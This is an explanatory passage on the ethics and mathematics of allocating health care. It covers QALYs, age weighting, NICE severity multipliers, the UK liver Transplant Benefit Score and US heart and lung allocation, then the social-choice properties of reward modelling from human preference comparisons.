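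Many people would ignore the difference between gaining nine years of life and gaining ten, though few would ignore the difference between a month and sixty years. A program could count lives equally whenever each patient would gain at least, say, five years. Someone would then have to justify that threshold, and patients forecast to gain 4.9 years would lose their entire claim to treatment because of a small prediction error.

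### Fair innings

When patients differ in age, the years they have already lived can matter as well as the number of lives saved and years gained. Harris (1985), in *The Value of Life*, imagines that one dialysis place is available for either a 70-year-old widower who lives alone or a 40-year-old mother of three. The mother can probably expect more years of life, and her children need her. She has also lived thirty fewer years, which would be a reason to prefer her even if both patients were childless and each would gain five years.

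This last reason is the fair innings argument, which holds that everyone should have the chance of a normal lifespan and that people who have already had one have a weaker claim to more years. The economist Alan Williams applied it to lifetime health, so that QALYs count for less if they go to people who have already had a reasonable number of healthy years.

His version can help disabled people. Suppose Ruth and Tom are both 50 and Ruth has been disabled since birth, so she has had 50 × 0.6 = 30 QALYs and he has had 50. Dividing each person's gain by their QALYs so far gives a tie, with 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2 for Ruth and 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2 for Tom. Any rule that favoured people with poor lifetime health more strongly would save Ruth.

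Nord accepts that the argument applies to extra years of life beyond the age of 75 or 80, but not to relief from suffering. He writes that there is a broad consensus in Norway and Sweden that older people have the same right to pain relief as the young. Weighting all QALYs by age in the same way would violate that consensus, so software would need data on whether a gain came from longer life or from better health.

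Age is also an imperfect sign of whether someone has had a full life. One defence of using it is that most old people have had one, and any allocation system makes some mistakes. *Healthcare Priorities* finds this defence more plausible for large-scale decisions, such as those of governments, than for decisions about individual patients. Software that ranks individuals by a national rule makes both kinds of decision at once. A program may also favour an age group even if it contains no age weight. The British liver score does this because of how far ahead it predicts survival.

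The public is divided on whether age should count. Browne and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred to help younger patients. But when NICE commissioned four workshops with 30 members of the public in 2025, the participants reached no consensus. Many wanted to give extra weight to conditions that affect the young, but became uncomfortable when they considered which older people would lose treatment as a result. A minority thought any use of age was discriminatory. The group was too small to represent the country, but ten hours of discussion can reveal conflicts that a short questionnaire would miss.

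### NICE's severity multipliers

NICE introduced its multipliers of 1.2 and 1.7 for severe conditions in 2022. It measures severity by how much future health patients stand to lose if they receive the care that is currently available:

absolute shortfall = QALYs expected without the condition − QALYs expected with current care

proportional shortfall = absolute shortfall ÷ QALYs expected without the condition

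The manual (NICE (2022)) sets the multipliers, and whichever shortfall gives the higher one applies.

| Multiplier | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.85 | Below 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 QALYs |
| 1.7 | 0.95 or more | 18 QALYs or more |

*A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) works through an imaginary condition in patients with an average age of 62. People of that age can expect 12.69 QALYs after discounting, while the patients can expect 6.03. The absolute shortfall is 6.66 QALYs and the proportional shortfall is 0.52, which are too small for the patients' gains to get extra weight.

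Discounting makes the absolute cut-offs hard to reach. At 3.5 per cent a year, even eighty years in full health come to fewer than 28 QALYs. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, examined 555 past decisions and found absolute shortfalls above 18 only in patients under 20. People with few expected QALYs can meet the proportional cut-off with a much smaller loss. An 85-year-old who loses 3.5 of an expected 4 QALYs has a proportional shortfall of 0.875 and qualifies for a multiplier of 1.2. A 40-year-old who loses 11 of an expected 18 does not qualify, despite losing about three times as much health.

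The cut-offs also create sudden jumps in the weight given to QALYs. If two groups of patients would each have 10 QALYs without their conditions, but can expect 1.6 and 1.4 with current care, their proportional shortfalls are 0.84 and 0.86. A drug that costs £40,000 per QALY is too expensive for the first group, but for the second the multiplier reduces that figure to £33,300, which is within NICE's threshold range. Participants in the NICE workshops found the cut-offs arbitrary, and some asked for a sliding scale.

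NICE chose the size of the multipliers largely for budgetary reasons. They replaced an earlier bonus of about 1.7 for treatments that extend life in patients expected to live less than two years, and NICE wanted to keep the average weight per decision the same. The average is now 1.125, compared with 1.116 before, and about 35 per cent of decisions now receive extra weight.

*Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales* (2026), a survey with 990 complete responses, found that public concern for severity begins at much lower shortfalls. The median respondent valued a health gain more as severity increased, up to a proportional shortfall of about 0.65, where the value levelled off. OHE's account of the same industry-funded survey puts the start of "severe" at around 0.5 and the highest weight near 1.7. The workshop participants, by contrast, became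 more cautious once they learned that extra spending on one treatment takes money from other patients, and many wanted NICE to use the multiplier rarely. A larger study of public preferences is under way, with its final report due at the end of 2027, according to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026).

The figures support their caution. A multiplier of 1.7 raises the top of NICE's threshold range from £35,000 to £59,500 per QALY. If the health service otherwise produces a QALY for about £13,000, as the York economists estimated, then spending £59,500 to gain one QALY means other patients lose more than four.

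The multiplier does not improve Ruth's position relative to Tom's. Both face immediate death, so both have a proportional shortfall of 1, and her gain becomes 10.2 while his becomes 17. Wailoo confirms that the calculation ignores past health, so Ruth's earlier years with a disability do not count.

Nord suggests changing the health weights to reflect concern for the worst off. In his example, the weight for blindness rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and the weight for severe short-sightedness from 0.8 to 0.95. Curing short-sightedness is then worth a sixth as much as curing blindness (0.05 ÷ 0.30), where before it was worth a third. Each extra year of a blind person's life counts for 0.7 instead of 0.4. But curing blindness is also worth half as much as before, relative to preventing a death. The new weights also combine how bad people think blindness is with how much priority someone has decided to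 give it, and an auditor could no longer separate the two by looking at the weights.

### Equity weights and equality itself

Severity multipliers don't account for whether patients were disadvantaged before they fell ill. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, which the health economist Richard Cookson helped to develop, calculates the gains and losses for each social group. Analysts can plot the total health gain against the effect on inequality, and they need equity weights only when improving total health conflicts with reducing inequality.

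A screening programme might serve a population in which the poorer half can expect 60 QALYs over a lifetime and the richer half 75. The programme could send letters, which richer people answer more often, or spend the same money on fewer letters and some home visits. A common formula weights the poorer half's gains by (75 ÷ 60)^*ε* relative to the richer half's, where *ε* measures aversion to inequality.

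| | QALYs, poorer half | QALYs, richer half | Total, *ε* = 0 | Total, *ε* = 1 | Total, *ε* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 30 | 80 | 110 | 117.5 | 126.9 |
| Letters and visits | 60 | 40 | 100 | 115.0 | 133.8 |

The ranking changes when the weight passes 1.33, which corresponds to an *ε* of about 1.3. Reporting that threshold lets people who disagree about *ε* see whether their disagreement affects the decision.

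Giving extra weight to gains for the worse off is different from valuing equality itself. *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources* also draws this distinction. Under a rule that gives extra weight, such as adding up square roots, harming the richer half is never an improvement unless someone else gains. A rule that values equality itself might take the average and subtract 0.6 for every QALY of difference between the groups. With lifetimes of 60 and 75 QALYs, the score is 67.5 − 0.6 × 15 = 58.5. Cutting the richer group's lifetimes to 60 raises the score to 60, although nobody has gained. With a smaller penalty, the cut would lower the score, but the greater equality would still count in the cut's favour.

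The two kinds of rule also need different data. Software that weights gains can score a patient from that patient's own record. If equality itself matters, the software also needs data about other people, because the value of treating a patient depends on how well everyone else is doing. The patient's score can then change when only other people's health has changed.

### Inequality in life satisfaction

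The same issue arises for wellbeing-years, because a total or an average doesn't depend on who has the satisfaction. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked 300 people in the UK to choose between descriptions of lives, which ranged from a thriving person's to that of someone lonely, poor and too ill to work. In some questions, participants chose between one life for certain and a gamble on a better or a worse one. In others, they acted as a policymaker and chose between a policy that gave everybody the same life and one that made some people better off and others worse off. They knew that the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose.

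Among participants who completed the questions that did not involve death, 79 per cent were averse to risk in their own lives and 87 per cent to inequality between people. The median participant gave a step down about twice as much weight as a step up in the personal questions and four times as much in the policy questions. Political views made no detectable difference.

Cooper and colleagues used the answers to find the level of satisfaction that, if everyone in the UK had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. They combined the participants' answers by scaling each person's utilities to have the same variance. The UK average is 7.45, and the equivalent equal level was between 5.69 and 6.99, depending on the method, which is 0.46 to 1.76 points lower. The largest reduction comes from using the policy questions and the median participant. It implies that a typical participant would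 accept a fall of nearly 1.8 points in average satisfaction if everyone then had the same level.

That figure is not robust, for two reasons. First, people tend to overweight very small probabilities, and the gambles involved probabilities as low as one in a million. When Cooper and colleagues applied a standard correction, the reductions shrank to between 0.30 and 0.74 points. Second, the policy questions may also have measured something besides aversion to inequality, because the unequal policy made some people worse off. A participant who thinks that governments should not harm anyone would reject it even if they did not object to inequality.

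Cooper and colleagues conclude that AI systems that make decisions for others, especially for large populations, should be more precautionary, because people take fewer risks with other people's lives than with their own. They also argue that any system that needs such numbers should have human supervision for now, and perhaps always. Precaution is easiest to apply when one option is equal and safe for everybody, as in the policy questions. There is no such option in Ruth and Tom's case, and a program that refused to choose between them would let both die.

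## Life-years in organ allocation algorithms

A donated organ stays usable for only hours, so transplant services set their ranking rule in advance and let software apply it. Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has ranked most patients who need a liver by a Transplant Benefit Score, an estimate of how many days of life each would gain from the liver on offer. The score does not adjust those days for quality, so it measures life-years, not QALYs. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the scheme's aims as more life-years from the available livers and fewer deaths among people waiting.

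Under the previous system, livers went to transplant hospitals by geographic zone, and each hospital chose the patient who seemed to need one most.

### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

The score combines two statistical models. The waiting-list model predicts how long a patient would survive without a transplant, and the post-transplant model predicts how long the same patient would survive with the liver on offer. The inputs include the patient's age, blood test results and time on the list, and features of the donor.

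Each model produces a curve showing the patient's chance of still being alive on each future day. Adding up these chances over five years gives the expected number of days alive in that period, which can be at most 1,826. Someone with an even chance of dying at once or surviving all five years has an expected 913 days. The score is then

expected days with the transplant − expected days without it.

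The five-year limit can change who comes first. In the example at the start, a transplant raises patient A's survival from two years to twelve and patient B's from one to nine, so A gains more. But if we stop counting after five years, A gains 5 − 2 = 3 years and B gains 5 − 1 = 4, so the liver goes to B. When two patients would both outlive the limit with a transplant, their ranking depends only on how soon each would die without one.

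The score does not rank everyone. Patients with sudden liver failure come first. Livers from donors who died after their circulation stopped still go to hospitals, which choose the recipient themselves. Some people also need a transplant because of symptoms that make life miserable but are unlikely to kill them soon, and they score almost nothing on a measure of life-years. The scheme reserves a share of livers, chosen by random draw, for a separate list that includes these patients. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) reports that 491 of 4,910 livers (10 per cent) went to this list through the draw.

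### Choosing the rule by simulation

Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe how the scheme's designers chose the score. They built both models from national registry data. They then took a separate group of patients, whom the models had not seen, and simulated who would have received each liver under the waiting-list model alone, the post-transplant model alone, and the difference between the two. Three imaginary patients show how the rules diverge:

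| | Years without a transplant | Years with one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Quentin | 1.5 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Rosa | 3.0 | 4.9 | 1.9 |

The waiting-list model alone puts Priya first, because she would die soonest without a transplant. The post-transplant model alone puts Rosa first, although she could safely wait. Ranking by the difference between the two models' predictions puts Quentin first. The designers compared the simulations by deaths on the waiting list and by total life-years, and judged that ranking by the difference was best. Neither measure includes how ill people feel while they wait.

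In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell (p < 0.0001) and survival after joining the list improved (p = 0.005), while survival after transplantation got no worse. Chance is an unlikely explanation for these improvements, but the p-values don't measure how many lives the scheme saved. Later figures from NHS Blood and Transplant are less striking. In the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adult patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list. Under the scheme, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent.

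The pandemic accounts for some of the disruption, since the service stopped offering livers to named patients for over three months in 2020. A before-and-after comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the score, because national sharing of livers replaced the geographic zones on the day the score took effect.

### Why older patients score higher

Seven patient groups questioned the role of age in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). (PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood.) They cite a 2024 study in which Attia and colleagues calculated scores for 1,808 people whom doctors in Edinburgh had assessed for a transplant, using representative synthetic data for the inputs their records lacked. On three standard measures of liver disease, including the British one, UKELD, the younger and older patients were equally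 ill. Their scores were very different:

| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 days | 1,317 days |

(Medians do not subtract exactly, so the last row differs slightly from the gap between the two above it.)

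Almost all of the difference comes from the predictions without a transplant. With a transplant, the two groups have similar predictions because both are likely to be alive for most of the five years, and the score ignores any later years, including the decades a 30-year-old may have ahead. Someone with the younger group's median forecast of 861 days without a transplant could score at most 1,826 − 861 = 965, even if the operation were certain to succeed and the liver lasted a lifetime. That is still well below the typical older patient's score.

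Older patients with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, could still score high enough to be likely to get an offer. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very severe disease, to score that high. The American and Eurotransplant systems, which rank by severity, showed no such preference for older patients.

A longer horizon could reverse the order. If an older patient would live 0.7 years without a transplant and 12 with one, and a younger patient 2.4 years without and 25 with, the transplant would add 11.3 years for the older patient and 22.6 for the younger. The scheme's designers chose five years because they lacked longer-term data, and the patient groups argue that there is now enough to look further ahead. But 25-year forecasts would have to rely on data from people who had their transplants 25 years ago, when surgery and drugs were different.

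### The case for the score and the trouble with its data

The score's preference for older patients is easier to defend if we consider later offers as well as the current one. A patient who will probably die within nine months without a transplant may have no other chance, while one who can expect to live more than two years may get a later offer, in which case both live. Death rates on the waiting list also became more equal across ages after the scheme began, as its defenders would hope.

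This defence depends on the later offer arriving. New patients with higher scores keep joining the list and go ahead of a younger person who has already waited for years. Waiting also causes harm that a count of days alive leaves out. One patient, who had a transplant at 39, told the charities they had waited more than three years and were too ill to work by the second. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had made plans for suicide while on the list.

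The 861 and 263 days are also hard to estimate because nobody can observe how long transplant recipients would have lived without their transplants. The usual statistical method counts them as alive up to the operation, then assumes they would have fared like similar patients who were still waiting. Before 2018, however, doctors gave livers to the patients who seemed to need them most, so recipients were probably sicker than the patients who stayed on the list, in ways the registry may not have recorded. A model fitted to such data will tend to overestimate how long patients would live without a transplant.

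If hospitals had been especially quick to operate on younger patients who got worse, fewer young people would have died on the waiting list, and the model would overestimate survival on the list most for the young. This would lower their scores for a reason unrelated to how much they stood to gain. This pattern is only a possibility, but Attia and colleagues name biased waiting-list data and short follow-up as reasons to doubt the predictions.

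The calculation has changed several times since 2018. In September 2019, an untested change to the liver software was accidentally released with new kidney and pancreas schemes, and it affected how many patients appeared as candidates for a liver. NHS Blood and Transplant removed it eight days later. The service re-estimated both models in October 2022. In May 2023, after committee discussions, it set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer, even though the factor was statistically significant.

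### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant presented draft recommendations from a formal review of the scheme in September 2025. The response in PSC Support's *NLOS* describes the main ones:

- the revised scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable;
- a needs-based score should include quality of life, and clinical factors beyond UKELD;
- patients should have a way to appeal against their priority;
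- patients and doctors should have a tool for calculating scores.

A needs-based score would change both the inputs and the rule for combining people's claims. In the table of imaginary patients, it ranks Priya, who is worst off, above Quentin, who would gain most. Removing age from the inputs would not guarantee equal scores for young and old patients, because blood test results and other illnesses also vary with age.

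Including quality of life would help people whose symptoms are severe relative to their risk of death. Suppose severe itching keeps someone at a health weight of 0.4, a transplant would raise this to 0.9, and they would live 4.5 of the next five years either way. The transplant would add no life-years but 4.5 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 2.25 QALYs. The same formula would lower the score of a patient with a lasting disability that a new liver cannot cure, as Harris objected. A score that counted only the burden of liver disease during the wait would avoid this. The review accepted that doctors lack a validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose.

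In December, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its review and that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the Edinburgh study, would lead the implementation. In September, PSC Support had complained that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made. It asked that hospitals stay free to allocate the livers outside the score until a revised scheme had proved fair. It called this arrangement a lifeline for some PSC patients, because it gave doctors some scope to shorten those patients' waits.

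### How the US lung score weighs survival against urgency

The United States has long given urgency extra weight when it allocates lungs. The score it introduced in 2005 looked one year ahead and subtracted the expected days without a transplant twice:

days with the transplant − 2 × days without it.

Suppose one patient would live 100 days of the next year without new lungs and 280 with them, and a second would live 150 without and 350 with. The second patient would gain more from a transplant, 200 days compared with 180. But the lung score subtracts twice the days lived without a transplant from the days lived with one, so the first patient scores 280 − 200 = 80 and the second scores 350 − 300 = 50. The first patient, whose need is more urgent, gets the lungs.

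In 2023 a points system called continuous distribution replaced this formula. At its launch, up to 25 of 100 points depended on how soon the patient was likely to die without a transplant, and up to 25 on the chance of surviving five years with one. The remaining points were for factors such as being a child, being hard to match and living near the donor. Urgency and survival earn points separately, so the total is not an estimate of life-years gained.

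To help set the weights, officials invited anyone interested to compare pairs of attributes, such as blood type and distance, and say which should matter more when choosing a patient.

### Asking about results instead of patients

US officials are considering the same kind of points system for hearts. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) object that asking people how to rank patients confuses means with ends. Someone may want the sickest patients to come first because they expect this to prevent the most deaths, and would change their mind if they learned that another ranking prevents more. The researchers therefore asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems, then used an optimisation program to find a ranking that produces the results those people prefer.

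In one comparison, the first system gained 9.7 life-years per donor heart and had 2,324 deaths a year on the waiting list. The second gained 10.4 life-years and had 1,632 deaths, but performed 55 fewer transplants a year for people from disadvantaged communities. Participants could prefer either system or call the choice too close. The software chose its questions in the light of earlier answers, and needed about 40 per person to estimate how much weight each of six results carried:

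| Result | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor heart | 0.37 |
| One-year survival of patients who do not get a transplant | 0.28 |
| Share of patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 |
| Distance each heart travels (shorter is better) | 0.04 |

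The 26 participants came from academic communities, and 14 of them had doctorates. Another 22 people gave up partway. Each participant answered ten further questions, and the estimated weights correctly predicted 76 per cent of the answers. Zilberstein and colleagues also asked language models to predict the answers of the 13 participants who had explained their choices in words. The best model, which also received the estimated weights, got 79 per cent right, compared with 82 per cent for the weights alone, a difference of four answers out of 130.

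### Scaling and averaging the participants

Averaging the participants' weights raises the problem of putting different people on one scale. Zilberstein and colleagues first convert each result to a range from 0 to 1. They then treat each participant's six weights as the coordinates of an arrow, scale every arrow to a length of 1, and average them. Maximising utility under the average weights is the same as maximising the sum of the participants' scaled utilities.

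The researchers also mention another normalisation, in which each person's weights add up to 1. This can give quite different answers from scaling by length, which gives more influence to people who care about many things. Suppose one participant cares only about life-years and another cares equally about all six results. If each person's weights add up to 1, life-years make up (1 + 0.167) ÷ 2 = 58 per cent of the combined weights. With arrows of length 1, the second participant has a weight of 0.41 on every result, 2.45 in total, against the first participant's total of 1, so life-years make up only 41 per cent.

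People also disagreed considerably about how much weight to give waiting-list survival. Their weights had a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20.

### What the heart benchmark measures

Zilberstein and colleagues used the averaged weights to train a neural network on data from January to March 2019. The network adds a correction to each patient's predicted gain in life-years, and the heart goes to the patient with the highest total. They then simulated April to December 2019 under this rule and three others. Current US policy groups patients into tiers, largely by urgency, and then ranks them by waiting time within each tier. A "greedy" rule gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life-years. A hindsight rule relies on advance information about which hearts and patients will arrive, so no real system could use it.

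| | Current policy | Greedy | Trained network | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
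| Share of hindsight value | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The last row divides each rule's value, according to the averaged weights, by the value of the hindsight rule. Most of the improvement from 0.66 to 0.95 comes from considering life-years, since the greedy rule reaches 0.92 without using the participants' answers. Those answers had a larger effect on who receives the hearts than on this ratio. Compared with the greedy rule, the trained network yields about a tenth of a life-year less per heart and raises the transplant rate for people from disadvantaged communities by more than five percentage points.

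A score of 0.95 means the network performs well when judged by these 26 people's averaged weights. It cannot show that the weights are right, or that patients, donors' families or the wider public would share them. The comparison also puts current policy at a disadvantage, because that policy was not designed to maximise this sum.

The life-years in the table are also predictions. No one can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else, so the simulation estimates this with survival models. The greedy rule and the network both favour patients with high predictions, including mistakenly high ones, and the simulation then counts those predictions as life-years gained. The researchers fitted the survival models to records from 1987 to 2022, which include the test months, so the predictions may look more reliable than they would be for new patients.

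Doctors and hospitals might also behave differently under a new rule. For example, some doctors might use a treatment more often if it moved patients up the list. Several of the same researchers argue in a separate 2026 paper that work on heart allocation should take such incentives into account, but a replay of 2019 cannot show how people would have responded.

Asking about totals, though, can miss some moral objections to how a system treats individuals. None of the six results includes age. A participant who chose 10.4 life-years per heart over 9.7 would not have learned whether the extra years came from passing over older patients, and a similar survey about livers could have missed the pattern that Attia and colleagues found. Adding transplant rates by age would fix that omission, but breaking results down by group only helps with groups that someone thought to include.

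## Learning what people value from their choices

The heart allocation researchers inferred people's values from their choices between pairs of options. AI companies use a similar method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train language models. Annotators read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Software then assigns each answer a score, chosen to fit the annotators' choices, and further training makes the model more likely to give high-scoring answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that all the leading laboratories use this technique.

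A health service could use the same method to learn how much people care about competing treatments. But before it adds up the scores, it needs to know what one point means for each person.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. If answers a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), the chance that someone prefers a to b is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

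Equal scores give each option a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 per cent. The lead equals the natural logarithm of the odds of being chosen. If someone picks option a 88 times in 100, its lead is ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12) = 1.99.

Only differences in score matter in this formula, so the zero is arbitrary, as it is for a utility function. The unit depends on how noisy a person's choices are. Suppose one answer is better for someone by an amount *d*, and *β* describes how consistently they choose. They then pick the better answer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*βd*)). A person with *d* = 2 and *β* = 1 is as likely to pick it as a person with *d* = 1 and *β* = 2. The fitted score difference is the product *βd*, so choices between the two answers cannot separate *β* from *d*, however many are collected.

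A score therefore measures what is at stake relative to the noise in a person's choices. A difference of ln 3, or 1.10, always means the person picks the better answer 75 per cent of the time, the usual definition of a just-noticeable difference. Anyone who adds up people's fitted scores is in effect using Edgeworth's unit, the just-noticeable difference.

### Adding up separate scores

Suppose a hospital wants software to write letters to patients, and asks Maya and Leo to compare short and long versions. Maya picks the short version 95 times in 100, which gives it a log-odds score lead of ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 2.94. Leo picks the long version 70 times in 100, which gives it a lead of 0.85. If the hospital adds their scores, the short version wins by about 2.1.

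This is the right result if Maya cares more about the letters than Leo does. But Leo may care just as much and have answered less consistently because he was tired or torn between two good reasons. If his *β* is a quarter of Maya's, his preference is worth 4 × 0.85 = 3.4 on her scale, and the long version should win. Unless the software limits fitted scores, someone who always gives the same answer has an infinite score and would outvote everybody else.

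Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, fitted separate scores to people's choices in four areas. In two of them, kidney allocation and the distribution of donated food, participants' preferences differed mostly in size, not direction. This kind of fit cannot show how much of that variation comes from how strongly people feel and how much from how consistently they choose.

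### How pooling turns intensity into headcount

Companies usually pool all the annotators' choices and fit one set of scores. If 60 people in 100 reliably prefer answer A and 40 reliably prefer B, A's score is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41 higher than B's. The gap would be the same even if A made each of the 60 better off by 1 and each of the 40 worse off by 10, a net loss of 340.

Noise in people's choices can help here, because people who care less choose less reliably. If everyone has a *β* of 1, the 60 people who prefer A pick it only 73 per cent of the time, and the 40 who prefer B almost never pick A. A then wins 44 per cent of the comparisons, so B scores higher. But if 75 people prefer A and 25 prefer B, A wins 55 per cent, even though choosing it would cause a net loss of 175. Raising the loss for each of the 25 from 10 to 1,000 would hardly change the scores, because they already pick B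 almost every time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled training has the same average effect on each person's welfare as a lottery that answers each question by picking an annotator at random and following that person's choice. The result assumes that the mix of questions is the same in use as in training, and that a fixed list of features captures people's preferences. In the example with reliable annotators, the lottery gives answer A 60 per cent of the time. Stronger optimisation pushes the model towards majority rule, under which it would give A every time.

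The loss function, the formula that training minimises, therefore contains a voting rule that few people chose deliberately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls it "the hidden ballot in the loss function".

With more than two answers, the voting rule is the Borda count, which dates from the eighteenth century. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that pooled scores rank each answer by how often people would prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. This favours compromises that few people object to over answers that some people love and others hate.

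Adding a near-copy of an answer can also change which answer wins the Borda count, which matters for language models because they can phrase one answer in many ways. Suppose again that 60 people prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, and that someone adds a clumsier wording of B that everyone ranks just below the original. A still wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. But B beats its copy every time, so B's share rises from 40 to (40 + 100) ÷ 2 = 70 per cent, and it overtakes A without anyone changing their mind. Giving less weight to answers that resemble many others would fix this, but the designers must then decide how similar two answers have to be to count as near-copies.

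These results assume that any answer can be given any score. In practice, the software calculates scores from features of the text, and Halpern and colleagues report that scores fitted this way can even reverse a unanimous preference. This happens because the same few parameters must also fit all the other comparisons.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility a model could have achieved to the average it does achieve. A distortion of 2 means people might get only half the benefit they could have had. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same *β*.

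They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β* ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−*β*) ÷ (1 − e^−*β*),

however many people take part. At *β* = 5, where someone with a full point at stake chooses correctly 99 per cent of the time, this limit is about 2.5.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80 value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. At *β* = 5, the 20 pick A 99 per cent of the time and the 80 pick it 38 per cent of the time, so A wins half its comparisons. The other answers also tie with each other, so every comparison looks like a coin toss, even though A has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08. If there are many answers, any method will probably fail to identify A as the best.

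The limit rises with *β*, so the possible loss grows as people choose more reliably. People's errors give some information about how much they care, so without errors their choices show only which answer each person prefers.

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) studies voters who rank all the options with this kind of noise. The table combines its results with Gölz and colleagues' result for maximal lotteries.

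| Voting rule | What it chooses | Worst-case distortion at *β* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | A random draw, with odds that no other lottery beats on average | 2.5 |
| Borda | The option that wins the largest share of comparisons | At most 5.1 |
| Copeland | The option that wins the most majority contests | At most 5.1 |
| Plurality | The option with the most first places | Over 70 with 150 options |
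| Random dictator | One random voter's favourite | Grows with the number of options |

Plurality and the random dictator do badly because they use only each voter's first choice. A maximal lottery always picks the option that beats every other by majority, if there is one. If majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X by equal margins, it gives each a one in three chance. Nash learning from human feedback, a method for training language models, applies this idea and achieves the best possible guarantee.

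Companies also limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues show that, under this limit, ordinary training on pooled scores can do much worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially with *β*. In their example, annotators mostly compare each of two answers with a third that the model can rarely give. The scores reflect how the two answers do against the third, so they can rank the two in the wrong order.

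Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch between the answers people compare and those the original model gives. They prove that, when the two match, a version of ordinary training with capped scores comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee. This is a good reason to collect comparisons of answers the model produces, but some distortion remains even then.

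### The comparison inside the bounds

These guarantees all assume the same *β* for everyone. Suppose the 80 people in the last example also have a full point at stake between A and the other answers, but choose hastily, with a *β* of 0.5. They still pick A 38 per cent of the time, so the data are the same. But the other answers have an average utility of 0.80 and A has 0.20, so A is the worst answer instead of the best.

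The shared *β* is thus an interpersonal comparison of the kind Robbins called a value judgement. Kopec and Wang's Harvard lecture slides, *Preferences & Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, contrast how two disciplines treat such comparisons, quoting computer scientists who write that the existence of comparable utilities "is rarely disputed" and an economist who calls comparisons "scientifically impossible". The distortion results show how much welfare a method can lose if the comparison is valid, but they are not evidence that it is valid.

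### Asking for more information

With only one comparison per person, a designer cannot tell whether a population is indifferent between two answers or evenly split between strong, opposing preferences. The designer needs to know this to maximise the Nash product of people's utilities instead of their sum.

Halpern and colleagues report that asking each person for two comparisons can be enough to identify the types of preference and how common they are, given some assumptions about how preferences relate to features of the answers. The designer can then maximise the Nash product or any other social welfare function. How quickly people choose may also indicate how much they care, though a fast answer can come from haste as well as conviction.

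### Protecting groups and minorities

A system that knows which group a user belongs to can give different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, describe a method that meets the best possible distortion guarantee for every group on a list at once, even when people belong to several groups. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best single choice of coffees would have been 28 per cent better than the result of ordinary Nash learning, but only 8 per cent better than that of the new method. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite, the loss almost disappears.

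A system can give different groups different answers about coffee, but when two groups disagree about who should receive a donor heart, it can't satisfy both. In such cases a designer might maximise the welfare of the worst-off group. Bradley-Terry scores are a poor basis for this, because their zero is arbitrary.

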